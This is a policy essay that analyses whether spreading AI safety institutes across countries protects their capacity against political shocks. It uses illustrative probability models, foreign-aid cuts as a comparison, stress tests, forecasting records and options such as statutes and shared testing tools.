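The 17% and 0.31 in the running example are invented, and nobody can replace them with measured figures. By November 2026, only about ten AI safety institutes existed, and the oldest were only three years old. They were not independent observations, because their governments watched one another, depended on the same American developers and reacted to the same news.

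### Three years without a closure

No government had closed its institute by then. The institutes' ages add up to roughly 20 years. If each institute had a 1.8% chance of loss per year, as in the example, the chance of seeing no losses would be about 70%. At 5% a year, it would still be 36%. Statisticians usually reject a theory only if it would produce the observed record less than 5% of the time. By that standard, the annual risk could be as high as 14%, which is a 78% chance of loss over a decade.

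Even that range holds only if the institutes' fates are independent. If they always survived or closed together, the record would amount to three years of data on a single institute, and an annual risk of 63% would be consistent with it.

The correlation between losses is even harder to estimate. Its formula divides by p(1 − p), and with no losses the estimate of p is zero, which gives zero divided by zero. A researcher could use yearly budget changes instead, but each institute has had at most three. With three observations, the changes at two unrelated institutes would have a correlation above 0.71 or below −0.71 half the time, assuming they are normally distributed. Ten institutes make 45 pairs, so about 22 would look strongly linked by chance even if none were related. Estimating a correlation of 0.31 to within about 0.1 would take more than 80 years of budgets.

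The risk of rare shocks is even harder to estimate. A shock with a 10% chance per decade has about a 3% chance of occurring in any given three years, so a three-year record will nearly always be calm whether or not the world is prone to such shocks. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should still see a 49% chance that the world is shock-prone after three calm years. Ruling that out at the 5% level would take nearly 300 calm years.

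Founding more institutes would not shorten the wait to observe enough shocks, because forty institutes would face the same shocks as ten. The additional institutes would only improve estimates of how much damage a shock does.

### Limits that hold without a model

Some limits on joint loss follow from arithmetic alone. Suppose each of the five invented institutes has a 17% chance of loss per decade, and nothing else is known. Out of 1,000 decades, each would close in 170. If all five closed in the same decades, the world would lose them all in 170, or 17%. That is the maximum, because any decade in which all five close is also one of the 170 in which the first closes.

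At the other extreme, the 850 closures (170 for each of five institutes) could all fall in different decades, since there are 1,000 decades. The chance of losing all five together could then be zero.

These limits are called Fréchet bounds. The chance that n events all happen is at most the chance of the least likely one, and at least the sum of their chances minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. For five institutes, the lower limit is above zero only when their average chance of loss exceeds 80%.

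Knowing how often pairs fail together narrows the range. If any given pair closes together in 73 of the 1,000 decades, the upper limit on the chance of losing all five falls to 7.3%, because losing all five includes losing that pair. The lower limit is still zero, since the institutes could fail in different groups of three and never all at once.

A chance of exactly 7.3% would require all five institutes to close together in 73 of every 1,000 decades, and at most one to close in any other decade. Real institutes would sometimes close in the same decade by coincidence, which is why the dependence models discussed earlier give only about 6%.

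The pairwise closure rates also limit the probability of less extreme outcomes. Five institutes form ten pairs, so 1,000 decades contain 730 cases of a pair closing together. A decade in which at least four institutes close accounts for at least six of those cases. There can be at most 121 such decades, so the chance that fewer than two institutes survive is no more than about 12%.

The bounds are most useful when one institute is much safer than the rest. If a sixth institute had a 2% chance of loss, the chance of losing all six could not exceed 2%, however closely their politics were linked. A planner who can't measure correlations might therefore get a firmer guarantee from one very secure institute than from several ordinary ones. But the 2% would have to include the risk from worldwide shocks, and three calm years provide little evidence about that risk.

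### Foreign aid as a comparison

Another approach is to look at older kinds of work that several governments fund. Foreign aid is a good candidate because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has decades of records on it.

According to the OECD's *Cuts in official development assistance*, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States all cut their aid in 2024, the first year they had all done so since 1995. All four cut it again in 2025. Someone who asked in 2023 how often these donors cut aid together would have found no case in the previous 28 years.

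The second round was much larger. Total aid from the 34 members and associates of the OECD's aid committee fell by 23.1% after inflation to $174.3bn, the largest annual fall on record, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three-quarters of the fall. Germany cut by 17.4%, France by 10.9%, Britain by 10.8% and Japan by 5.6%. This was the first year in which all five of the largest donors cut aid.

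Eight members raised their aid: Hungary by 45.7%, Spain by 10.7%, Sweden by 9.6%, Luxembourg by 8.9%, Iceland by 3.6%, Denmark by 3.0%, Norway by 1.7% and Italy by 0.03%. Norway's increase was 3.2bn kroner (roughly $300m), much of it support for Ukraine, according to Norad's *Key aid figures 2025*. Ireland, South Korea and Spain had all planned increases, but only Spain delivered one.

Other donors as a group replaced none of the American money and cut their own aid by about 8%, according to the OECD. Twelve countries outside the committee that also report their aid to the OECD together gave about $0.6bn more than the year before, which is less than two cents for each dollar America withdrew. Most of that increase came from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

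The next few years look similar. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) projects that sixteen members will cut a combined $12bn in 2026 while seventeen others add $0.7bn. It attributes the cuts to tight budgets, geopolitical tension, pressure to spend more on defence and a preference for domestic priorities. These common factors could also affect institutes. American influence can't be the whole explanation, because the four donors first cut together while Joe Biden was still president.

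Money for a narrow field can fall even further than the total. KFF's *Donor Government Funding for Global Family Planning Fell 43% in 2025* reports that America provided 43% of the money for family planning in poorer countries in 2024, but gave only $24m a year later. The other governments gave $751m, down from $780m, and only Norway increased its funding.

Ukraine is the main exception. America cut its aid to Ukraine by 91%, but 23 other members of the committee gave more, and the EU's institutions raised their support by 65% to $34.6bn. Total aid rose by 18.7%, though the EU provided much of it as loans. The Kiel Institute's *Ukraine support after 4 years of war* (2026), which also counts weapons, found that European military aid was 67% above its 2022–2024 average, but total military aid was still 13% below average. Germany and Britain provided much of the military aid.

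Europeans probably replaced American support for Ukraine because the war threatened them directly, whereas the benefits of family planning went to people elsewhere. AI safety institutes may be closer to the Ukrainian case. When Mythos alarmed ministers in 2026, several governments put more into their own institutes while Washington was restricting its center. If ministers came to see testing as a service to the world, the rest of the aid record would be the better guide.

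The comparison is weak in several other ways:

- Aid costs a government billions, so cutting it frees money for other things. Closing an institute that costs £60m a year, or much less, saves almost nothing.
- Pressure to spend more on security hurts aid but could help a body with "security" in its name.
- Part of the fall in aid came from the end of temporary spending, for instance on refugees from Ukraine. The Devpolicy Blog's *The confederacy of cutters*, which analysed the OECD's data, concluded that ordinary budget cuts were still the largest part.
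- Cuts of 11% or 17% would not count as the loss of an institute. Among the large donors, only America came close to that standard.
- Aid came to mind as a comparison partly because it had just collapsed. A fair sample would include work that governments kept funding through bad years.

The record is therefore better evidence that several governments can cut back in the same year than that they would all stop. It also shows how much the total depends on the largest funder. America provided about 30% of aid in 2024. Britain provides about four-fifths of the combined budget of the four institutes compared earlier, so a British cut as deep as America's aid cut would reduce that total by 46%, even if no other country cut anything.

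### Stress tests

A stress test estimates how much damage a disaster would do, without estimating how likely it is. The method became well known in 2009, when American regulators asked the country's 19 largest banks how much they would lose in a deeper recession. For AI safety institutions, a planner names a scenario, lists how it could hurt each institution, and counts how many would survive. The list should cover elections, budget, law, funders and model access.

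Small administrative details belong on the list as well. When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, a memo from the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing "probationary" employees. These are people who were recently hired, transferred or sometimes promoted, and they are much easier to dismiss than other federal staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025). GZERO Media's *Trump plans firings at NIST, tasked with overseeing AI* pointed out that the institute could be especially vulnerable because it was founded in 2023. Someone who looked only at elections and budgets would have missed this weakness.

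Suppose that in 2029 a deep recession leads governments to cut permanent programmes by a quarter and let temporary funding run out. In the same year, the US government bars American developers from sharing unreleased models with any foreign government for two years. The table applies this scenario to the institutes of Britain, the United States, Japan and Australia as they were in 2026. Entries that begin with "J" are judgements that others could reasonably make differently.

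| | Britain | United States | Japan | Australia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elections | General election due by August 2029 | Presidential election in November 2028 | Upper house election in 2028 | Federal election due in 2028 |
| Budget | £60m a year until 2029/30, plus £120m. J: lasting | $10m a year from Congress. J: lasting | ¥380m from a supplementary budget. J: temporary | A$29.4m over four years. J: temporary |
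| Law | J: ministers could close it without new legislation | Duties not set in law, though a bill was before Congress in 2026 | J: ministers could close it without new legislation | J: ministers could close it without new legislation |
| Funder | J: its own government only | J: its own government only, once a two-year loan ends | J: its own government only | J: its own government only |
| Access to unreleased American models | Ends | J: continues | Ends, J: with little to lose | Ends, J: with little to lose |
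| Result | J: survives, impaired | J: survives, results stay secret | J: lost | J: lost |

Two of the four institutes survive, and they keep about 70% of the four budgets combined. The loss in ability to test unreleased American models is much greater, because only the American center could still do so. No other institute could repeat its tests, and if the center could not publish, nobody outside Washington would learn what it found.

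The result depends heavily on the judgement that Britain's funding is not temporary. Britain's current funding plan ends in 2029/30, about when Australia's four years would run out, but the table treats only Australia's money as temporary because Britain set AISI's funding in its normal multi-year budget and has already added to it. If the Treasury let AISI's funding lapse too, the surviving share would fall from about 70% to 8%. Changing the judgement on Japan would add a third surviving institute but very little money. A planner with limited time should therefore study the British budget first.

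A planner can also run the test backwards, starting from the disaster and asking what would cause it. Closing every institute would take separate decisions in about ten jurisdictions. But Washington could end all government tests of unreleased American models with two decisions, by banning foreign testers and closing the American center.

Stress tests don't estimate how likely a scenario is, so they can't show whether it deserves an expensive precaution. They also cover only dangers that someone has thought of. A group that ran its first test in 2024 might well have left out the dismissal of probationary staff or an export order against a model.

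### Asking experts, and what forecasters got wrong

Planners still have to judge how likely the scenarios are, and when data are lacking, they often ask experts. In a careful elicitation, each expert gives probabilities separately, explains them, sees the others' reasons, and then revises. The organisers may also give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers.

One predictable mistake in such exercises is overconfidence. In an early experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but more than 40% of the right answers fell outside them.

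Experts can overestimate the probability of joint events, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the early 1980s. They asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability of a break in diplomatic relations between America and the Soviet Union, and another group to estimate the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher probabilities, which violates the Fréchet bound that a joint event can't be more likely than any of its parts. A vivid story about a worldwide backlash that closes every institute could mislead experts in the same way.

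The opposite mistake is to ask about each institute separately and multiply the answers, which assumes independence. It is better to ask conditional questions, such as how likely Canada is to close its institute in a decade when Britain closes its own. The organisers can then check the answers against each other, because the chance that both close should be the same whether they start from Britain or from Canada.

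Asking more experts helps little if they read the same news and share the same opinions. By the formula for the effective number, ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent experts. Those who know the institutes best may also work for them or receive their grants.

Forecasts about the American institute illustrate some of these difficulties. In February 2025, sources at NIST, the institute's parent agency, expected 497 job cuts that would leave the institute "gutted", according to *US AI Safety Institute will be gutted, Axios reports*. The journalist Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute seemed "effectively done for". But it survived under a new name, and a year later it was testing models from more companies.

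Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, ran a market on whether anyone would announce the American institute's closure during 2025. At one point after the institute was renamed, the market had 38 traders and its price implied a 48% chance. It resolved to "no" in January 2026, but the traders disagreed about whether that was right. One argued that the new center was not about safety, so the old institute had effectively closed. Another replied that much of the new mission was the same work. The 48% probably reflected this disagreement about what counted as closure, as well as uncertainty about what would happen.

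In a second Manifold market, from 2024, 14 traders put the chance that Congress would give the institute more money for the 2026 fiscal year if Trump won the election at 26%. Congress kept providing about $10m a year, so the increase apparently did not happen. One or two outcomes can't show whether the prices were accurate, since events with a 48% chance fail to happen about half the time. Both markets also covered only one institute, but a planner worried about joint loss needs to know how likely two or more are to fail together.

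The OECD's forecast of foreign aid erred in the other direction. In June 2025 it projected a fall of 9% to 17% for that year, based largely on governments' stated plans, and aid fell by 23%. A forecast on the Devpolicy Blog, based on one person's judgement of each donor from policy documents and news reports, had a central estimate of $166.3bn, very close to the actual $165.5bn in the same prices. The forecaster reported this success himself, and he had wrongly expected aid from donors without announced cuts to keep up with inflation, when it fell by 8%.

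## The case for spreading institutions, premise by premise

The argument for having AI safety institutions in many countries rests on four premises:

1. Political shocks threaten the institutions' capacity.
2. Countries do not share these shocks perfectly.
3. An institution that survives in one country can do the work lost in another.
4. The protection is worth the cost of duplication.

The argument fails if any one of them is false. Each can also be partly true, and then spreading gives only partial protection.

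### Do political shocks threaten capacity?

The record so far is the best reason to doubt that political shocks disrupt the work of AI safety institutes. By November 2026 no government had closed its institute, and several had raised their institutes' budgets during two years of political upheaval. Transformer wrote in July that the American center, CAISI, wasn't under threat but had been "sidelined". Its staff went on testing models as they had under the Biden administration. A sceptic could conclude that political shocks change what institutes are called and how politicians talk about them, but not the work they do.

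Transformer's account of the June export order shows how the center was sidelined. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company switched it off, but its results seem to have had little effect on the order. The order came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. The center still had its staff, budget and access to models. A government can therefore make an institute's work nearly useless without reducing its capacity, and a count of closures won't show this. The count also covers just three years, which is too short to rule out a high risk.

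Another objection is that some shocks correct bad policy. An institute can waste money, look for the wrong dangers or grow too friendly with the companies it examines, and voters should be able to change or close it. Spreading is fairly easy to defend here, because it leaves each country free to correct its own institute. Canadians who think theirs is a mistake can close it without persuading anyone in Japan. They can also compare it with other institutes, if those work differently. They may not, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that governments often had British help in setting up institutes like AISI, and a flaw in the British design could have spread with that help.

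### How institutions differ from assets

The main reason to doubt the second premise is that stock markets fall together in a crash. This worry applies to institutions only to the extent that they resemble financial assets, and they differ in several ways.

Share prices in different countries fall together partly because the same people own shares in many countries. An investor who loses heavily in New York may have to sell shares in Toronto to repay a loan, which pushes prices down there too. Institutes have no price and no common owner, so when Washington restricts its center, that doesn't force a sale in Canada. One of the channels that spread a market crash is missing, which is a reason to expect the correlation between institutes to rise less in a crisis than the correlation between share prices.

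A share price can also show within minutes that investors think a company is in trouble. Institutes have no share price, so their decline shows up slowly, in resignations, yearly budgets and reports that stop appearing. The public learned about the American center's informal reporting to the White House from two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press.

An investor who sees trouble coming can move part of her money elsewhere, but a government can't sell part of its institute to another country. A foundation can redirect its future grants, but it can't take back the training it has already paid for. The same constraint protects institutes from panic, because nervous owners can't all sell at once.

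The largest difference is in recovery, since a share price can rise again without help but a closed institute may lose its staff for good. Many of AISI's technical staff took a pay cut to join from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. If AISI closed, its testers could leave for better-paid jobs, and a later government would have to persuade them to come back. The American center may soon be a test of how much a change of politics can repair. In November the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 to 44 in the Senate, as Lau and colleagues reported. The new Congress could give the center more money in 2027, but it can't make former staff return.

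In the running example, rebuilding greatly lowers the risk of losing every institute. Suppose that each of the five invented institutes has an independent 17% risk of loss per decade. If nobody ever rebuilds one, each has a 61% chance of being gone after fifty years, and the chance that all five are gone is 8.2%. If governments instead replace a lost institute after about five years on average, the chance that all five are missing at once at any point in the fifty years is about 0.02%. Shared shocks would raise both the 8.2% and the 0.02%. But even unrelated losses in different decades can eventually leave no institutes if nobody rebuilds in between, and a surviving institute is valuable partly because its staff and software make rebuilding quicker.

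Private groups probably share more political risk than government institutes do. Leicht argued in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that American AI safety groups grew from a few funders and sources of recruits, copied one another's design, and so came to hold similar views. Outsiders see them as a single movement, and a failure by one damages the rest. His example is the defeat of SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate advanced AI. Some groups had staked everything on the bill, and the backlash hurt most of the others too. By this reasoning, a new office in another country adds little protection if it has the same funders, staff and opinions as the existing one. Government institutes are less alike, because each answers to its own ministers.

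### The Canadian and Australian elections of 2025

Politics can also produce opposite reactions in different countries, which would make a group of institutes safer than if their political risks were independent. The best-known possible examples are two elections held within a week of each other in 2025.

At the start of 2025, Canada's governing Liberals trailed the Conservatives by about 20 points, according to Liebich, in *Canada*. Mark Carney, a former central banker, then replaced Justin Trudeau as Liberal leader, while President Trump imposed tariffs and spoke of making Canada the 51st American state. The Liberals won on 28 April, with 43.1% of the vote to the Conservatives' 41.7% on the early count (Beaumont, 2025, *Centre-left Liberals make stunning comeback to win Canadian election*). Five days later Australians re-elected their Labor government, also against earlier expectations.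 During the Australian campaign, the NZ Herald reported polling in which 66% of people thought their country could no longer count on the United States, up from under 40% the previous June.

Policy Magazine's *The View from Europe* concluded that both governments had clearly benefited from hostility to Trump, but the Canadian evidence allows other readings. Policy Options described survey results from a year before the election that already suggested the Liberals would do much better under Carney, mostly by attracting supporters of other parties. If so, the change of leader might have saved them even without hostility to Trump. The American Conservative argued that Trump frightened left-wing voters into uniting behind Carney and did not damage the Conservatives at all. The results fit this account, since the smaller New Democratic Party lost 17 seats and the Conservatives did far better than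 the 34% they won in 2021. On that reading, by uniting his opponents, Trump still helped decide who governs Canada.

*Can Donald Trump Shape the Outcome of Elections Abroad?*, a study in *Social Science Quarterly*, notes that experts and news outlets labelled the Canadian and Australian elections "anti-Trump", but treats his actual influence on voters as an open question. In at least one clear counterexample, described in Harvard International Review's *A Toxic Brand*, a candidate backed by the populist right won Poland's presidency a few weeks later despite the unpopularity of Trump's tariffs. Canada and Australia are also poor independent tests, since they are similar countries that voted in the same week amid the same headlines.

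None of these elections was about AI institutes. Australia's re-elected government went on to fund one, and Carney's government kept Canada's, but nobody knows whether their opponents would have done otherwise. Still, the elections make it plausible that hostility in Washington strengthens governments elsewhere that keep their distance from it. In the partial-shock model, a shock strikes in one decade out of ten and raises each institute's risk from 10% to 80%. If one of the five countries reacts against the shock, so that its institute's risk falls to 5% instead, the chance of losing all five drops from 3.3% to 0.2%. This works only for shocks that start abroad and provoke a reaction, which a recession or a worldwide loss of interest in AI safety would not do.

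The growth in institutes during 2026 seems to have been mainly a reaction to AI itself, not to Washington. Australia opened its institute and Germany decided to found one while Washington was restricting its own, and Britain promised AISI more money. But the British announcement came on 24 October, two days after governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* quoted a government statement about cyber and biological threats, with no mention of Washington. These governments might have acted in the same way under a friendlier American administration. This matters because a reaction against Washington would last as long as the hostility did, while alarm about AI could fade in every country at once.

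### Can one institute do another's work?

Testing carries over best between countries, because a model has the same weaknesses in London as in Washington and the developer can fix them whoever reports them. AISI's findings in the documents released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable show that a foreign institute can do this work while the American one publishes nothing. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in October that AISI was testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

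AISI's independence may even make its results more persuasive than an American agency's. Mint's columnist pointed out that AISI has no commercial interest in the companies and works at some distance from Silicon Valley. Cavanaugh and Camilleri similarly argued that an institute belonging to neither America nor China, the two countries that dominate AI, could act as an honest broker between them.

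Advice to governments carries over much less well from one country to another. AISI has influence in London because its people are close to those in power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Neither connection helps in Washington, where a foreign institute can publish and brief but takes no part in officials' decisions about whether to block a model. Foreign advice can even be held against those who give it. In his essay on the AI safety movement, Leicht recalled that Senator Ted Cruz portrayed GovAI, a British think tank, as a foreign agent because of its policy work in America. European officials are similarly wary of American groups.

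British findings do not bind American companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, says that AISI isn't a regulator. The committee says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see models before release or hear about incidents, or that a company will act when its own assessment of a risk differs from the public one. It also notes that firms based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach, develop most of the leading models.

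That objection is weaker than it sounds, because the American center can't bind the companies either. Transformer reported that nobody in the federal government or at the leading developers has a legal duty to listen to it. When AISI steps in for CAISI, one adviser without legal power replaces another. Private evaluators can't bind companies either, and a company can limit their access or stop using them. But no foreign institute can replace the American government's own power over American companies. Lutnick used that power in June to stop a model everywhere at once, which a British minister could not have done.

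Britain may soon gain some powers of its own through an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government proposed on 19 October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and punish those that refuse. A developer could fall under the bill merely because a British energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, described a much narrower clause, which lets the government gather information after an incident caused by losing oversight or control of an AI agent. When an MP asked the minister for an example of such an incident, he said he might have to write to her.

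The narrower account fits the government's stated purpose of learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from happening again. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government will fill in the details later, through further legislation and consultation with industry, and the extent of the power will depend on those details. But even the broad version, as described, gives AISI no general right to test a model before its release.

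The MPs' committee wants to go further and has asked for an AI safety and security bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit a model's release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. AISI would supply the evidence and the regulator would act on it. An American company that wanted British customers would have to respond to British findings. It could still release the model elsewhere and, if it thought the rules too heavy, leave Britain out.

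Standards agreed between countries might reach further than British law. Andy Burnham wants the G20 to accept what he calls a Manchester Compact in 2027, and AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office. If large markets adopted the same standards, a developer would find it harder to avoid all of those markets. The Compact doesn't exist yet, and the United States, a G20 member, would have to agree to it.

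Secrecy limits how much of the lost work a second institute can pick up. AISI's staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, so they can't simply hand their notes to another country. The government also intends to limit information sharing under the cyber bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. That would include Canada, Australia and France, but not Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, which also belong to the network of institutes.

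The third premise therefore holds for finding weaknesses and developing methods but mostly fails for advising and controlling. Even for testing, it holds in only one direction, because AISI can cover much of what a smaller American center stops doing, but no other institute is large enough to cover for AISI.

### The cost of duplication

Critics of spreading have a good argument about scale. Every institute needs managers, lawyers who can negotiate with developers, secure offices and people to run its computers before it can test a model. Suppose these jobs take 20 people at each institute and 200 people are available worldwide. One institute would have 180 testers, while five institutes of 40 people would have 100 in total.

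If each institute has a 17% chance of being lost, the average number of testers left after a decade is 149 with the single institute and 83 with the five. Having five lowers the chance of ending up with no institute at all from 17% to 3.3% in the partial-shock model. Choosing five therefore means having 80 fewer testers in every decade without losses, but avoiding a complete loss in about 14 decades out of 100. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the extra testers would find and how much harm would follow if nobody tested anything, and nobody has measured either.

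Concentration also puts people where the developers are. Most leading American developers have their headquarters around San Francisco, and the officials with power over them are in Washington. An extra American tester can talk to the engineers who built a model and may be in the room when officials discuss it, which a tester in Nairobi or Canberra usually can't do. Critics could reasonably say that the next £10m should go to CAISI, whose whole budget is smaller than that. A draft bill in Congress would have authorised $100m for it, but the version a House committee took up in June 2026 authorised $20m, the most the committee's rules allowed.

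Political donors in America face a similar choice. In *The Flood*, Leicht urged those who care about AI safety to fund a range of "uncorrelated bets", meaning separate groups that appeal to different parties and can disagree in public. He granted that there is a serious case for a single organisation with a single strategy, since a divided movement may never win enough power to pass a law. But he argued that extra money soon stops helping, because once a group has persuaded some politicians to care, more spending mostly buys expensive election fights. He pointed to a congressional primary in New York in which groups for and against AI regulation spent heavily, and a $19m effort for a candidate who supported AI safety failed.

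One lost primary is weak evidence, and testing models differs from campaigning. A team of five may be too small to test a model properly, so extra staff at a small institute could be worth more than average. Leicht's reasoning fits large institutes better, because AISI's 201st employee probably adds less than the 32nd in Tokyo.

The strongest reply to the critics is that governments mostly don't choose between funding their own institute and funding someone else's. If Australia closed its institute, its A$7m a year would go back to the Australian treasury, not to AISI, so the alternative to spending it on duplication is less testing overall. Charitable funders do face the trade-off, because their grants can cross borders. Everyone faces it when hiring skilled people. If a new German institute hired its first 30 testers from AISI, the world would gain a second location but no extra testers.

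### A sixth institute or a safer fifth

With five institutes in the partial-shock model, the chance of losing all of them is 3.3%. Adding a sixth institute like the others lowers it to 2.6%. Keeping five but cutting one institute's chance of loss in a shock from 80% to 30% lowers it to 1.2%.

This is because nearly all of the danger comes from shock decades. In a calm decade, the chance of losing all five institutes to separate local events is one in 100,000. In a shock, each institute has an 80% chance of loss, and those chances multiply. A sixth institute therefore multiplies the risk by 0.8, which cuts it by only a fifth. Protecting one existing institute lowers its chance of loss in a shock from 80% to 30%, which cuts the risk by more than three-fifths. A planner who relied on new institutes alone would need ten in total to get the risk below 1.2%, because nine would still leave it at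 1.3%.

The comparison changes if more than one institute has to survive. The table gives the chance of falling short of each minimum.

| Change | At least one must survive | At least two | At least three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (five institutes) | 3.3% | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| Add a sixth similar institute | 2.6% | 6.6% | 9.1% |
| Cut one institute's risk in a shock from 80% to 30% | 1.2% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
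| Cut every institute's risk in a shock from 80% to 70% | 1.7% | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| Add a sixth institute with a 30% risk in a shock | 1.0% | 4.5% | 8.1% |

Protecting one institute is better than adding a sixth if the goal is for at least one or two to survive. If three have to survive, adding a sixth is slightly better, because one well-protected institute can't do the work of three. Adding a country whose politics react less to the shock is the best option in every column, as long as such a country exists and is willing to pay.

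Ordinary precautions are much more useful to a planner who cares about average capacity than to one who fears losing every institute. If an institute's risk in a calm decade falls from 10% to zero, its overall chance of loss drops from 17% to 8%, since calm decades are nine times as common as shocks. Cutting its risk in a shock from 80% to 30% instead lowers the overall chance only to 12%. But removing the calm-decade risk from all five institutes would leave the chance of losing them all at 3.3%.

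Protecting one institute lowers the chance of total loss by about 2 percentage points, and adding a sixth similar institute lowers it by about 0.7. If all that matters is that at least one institute survives, protection is better value as long as it costs less than about three times as much as a new institute. Published budgets give a rough cost for a small new institute (Australia's is A$7m a year), but nobody knows what it would cost to cut an institute's risk in a shock from 80% to 30%, or whether any government could do it. The calculation also leaves out the model testing that a new institute would do in the meantime.

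### Ways to reduce exposure

If an institute is founded by statute, a government must win a vote before it can close it. CAISI has no such statute. Britain's government once promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, but in November 2026 the MPs' committee still described the country as having no legislative framework for the safety of advanced AI.

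A statute protects an institution less than it seems to. Congress made the US Agency for International Development an independent agency by law in 1998, but the Trump administration still dismantled it in 2025. In Britain, a government with a secure majority can repeal a law within months. Statutes help most where the executive doesn't control the legislature, as in the United States after the 2026 elections.

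The content of the statute matters too. A law guaranteeing that CAISI exists would not have stopped the administration from blocking its reports in June 2026. A legal duty to publish, with an exception for details that would help attackers, would have come closer to addressing that problem. Laws also protect bad institutes, and the objection about correcting policy is strongest in those cases. A compromise is to require the legislature to renew the institute every five or ten years, so that voters can end it openly. A hostile government could easily let the institute lapse at the renewal date, so a prudent legislature wouldn't schedule renewal just after an election.

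Multi-year funding, which Britain has promised AISI, gives an institute time to look for alternatives. Parliament still votes public money each year, so the promise is a political commitment that a new government could reopen. Multi-year funding probably protects best against ordinary budget disputes, which in the model means it lowers the risk more in calm decades than in a shock.

Mixed funding suits private groups better than government institutes, which would lose credibility if the companies they test helped to pay for them. Leicht suggested in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* that groups could find more funders by specialising, because a group known for its work on national security or jobs can apply to people who would never fund "AI safety". In *The Flood* he expected employees of AI developers to become large donors once their companies go public. That would add many funders with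 different political views, but their fortunes would all depend on the share prices of a few AI companies. A fall in those prices could reduce most of their gifts in the same year.

Giving AISI a legal right of access to models would lower its exposure to informal pressure from Washington, though not to a formal American order. It could also discourage companies from releasing models in Britain. Smith cited GovAI research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States, and she blamed regulation. The figures fit that explanation, but Britain had no law on advanced AI models, so its 7% must have other causes, and perhaps some of the EU's 11% does too. If a strict law did lead developers to avoid Britain, AISI would have a right to test models that companies no longer offered there.

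Open tools such as AISI's Inspect are the cheapest protection because much of the work is already done. They don't make AISI less likely to close, but they let another institute take over faster, which matters a great deal in the fifty-year example. Cavanaugh and Camilleri thought Inspect could become the industry standard, but only with sustained government support, so the tool is exposed to British politics until someone else can maintain it.

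Plans for moving staff receive the least attention, though they may be the most valuable because an institute's people are the hardest part of it to replace. Britain and Australia have discussed exchanging staff, which would at least let testers learn how the other institute works. A serious plan would settle in advance who offers jobs to whom, how quickly visas and security clearances come through, and what testers may reveal about models they examined under a non-disclosure agreement. Developers would have to agree to the disclosure terms. Nationality would still be a problem. The June order barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from the company's models, and a British tester who moved to Washington after AISI closed might likewise be unable to do the work she had moved there for.
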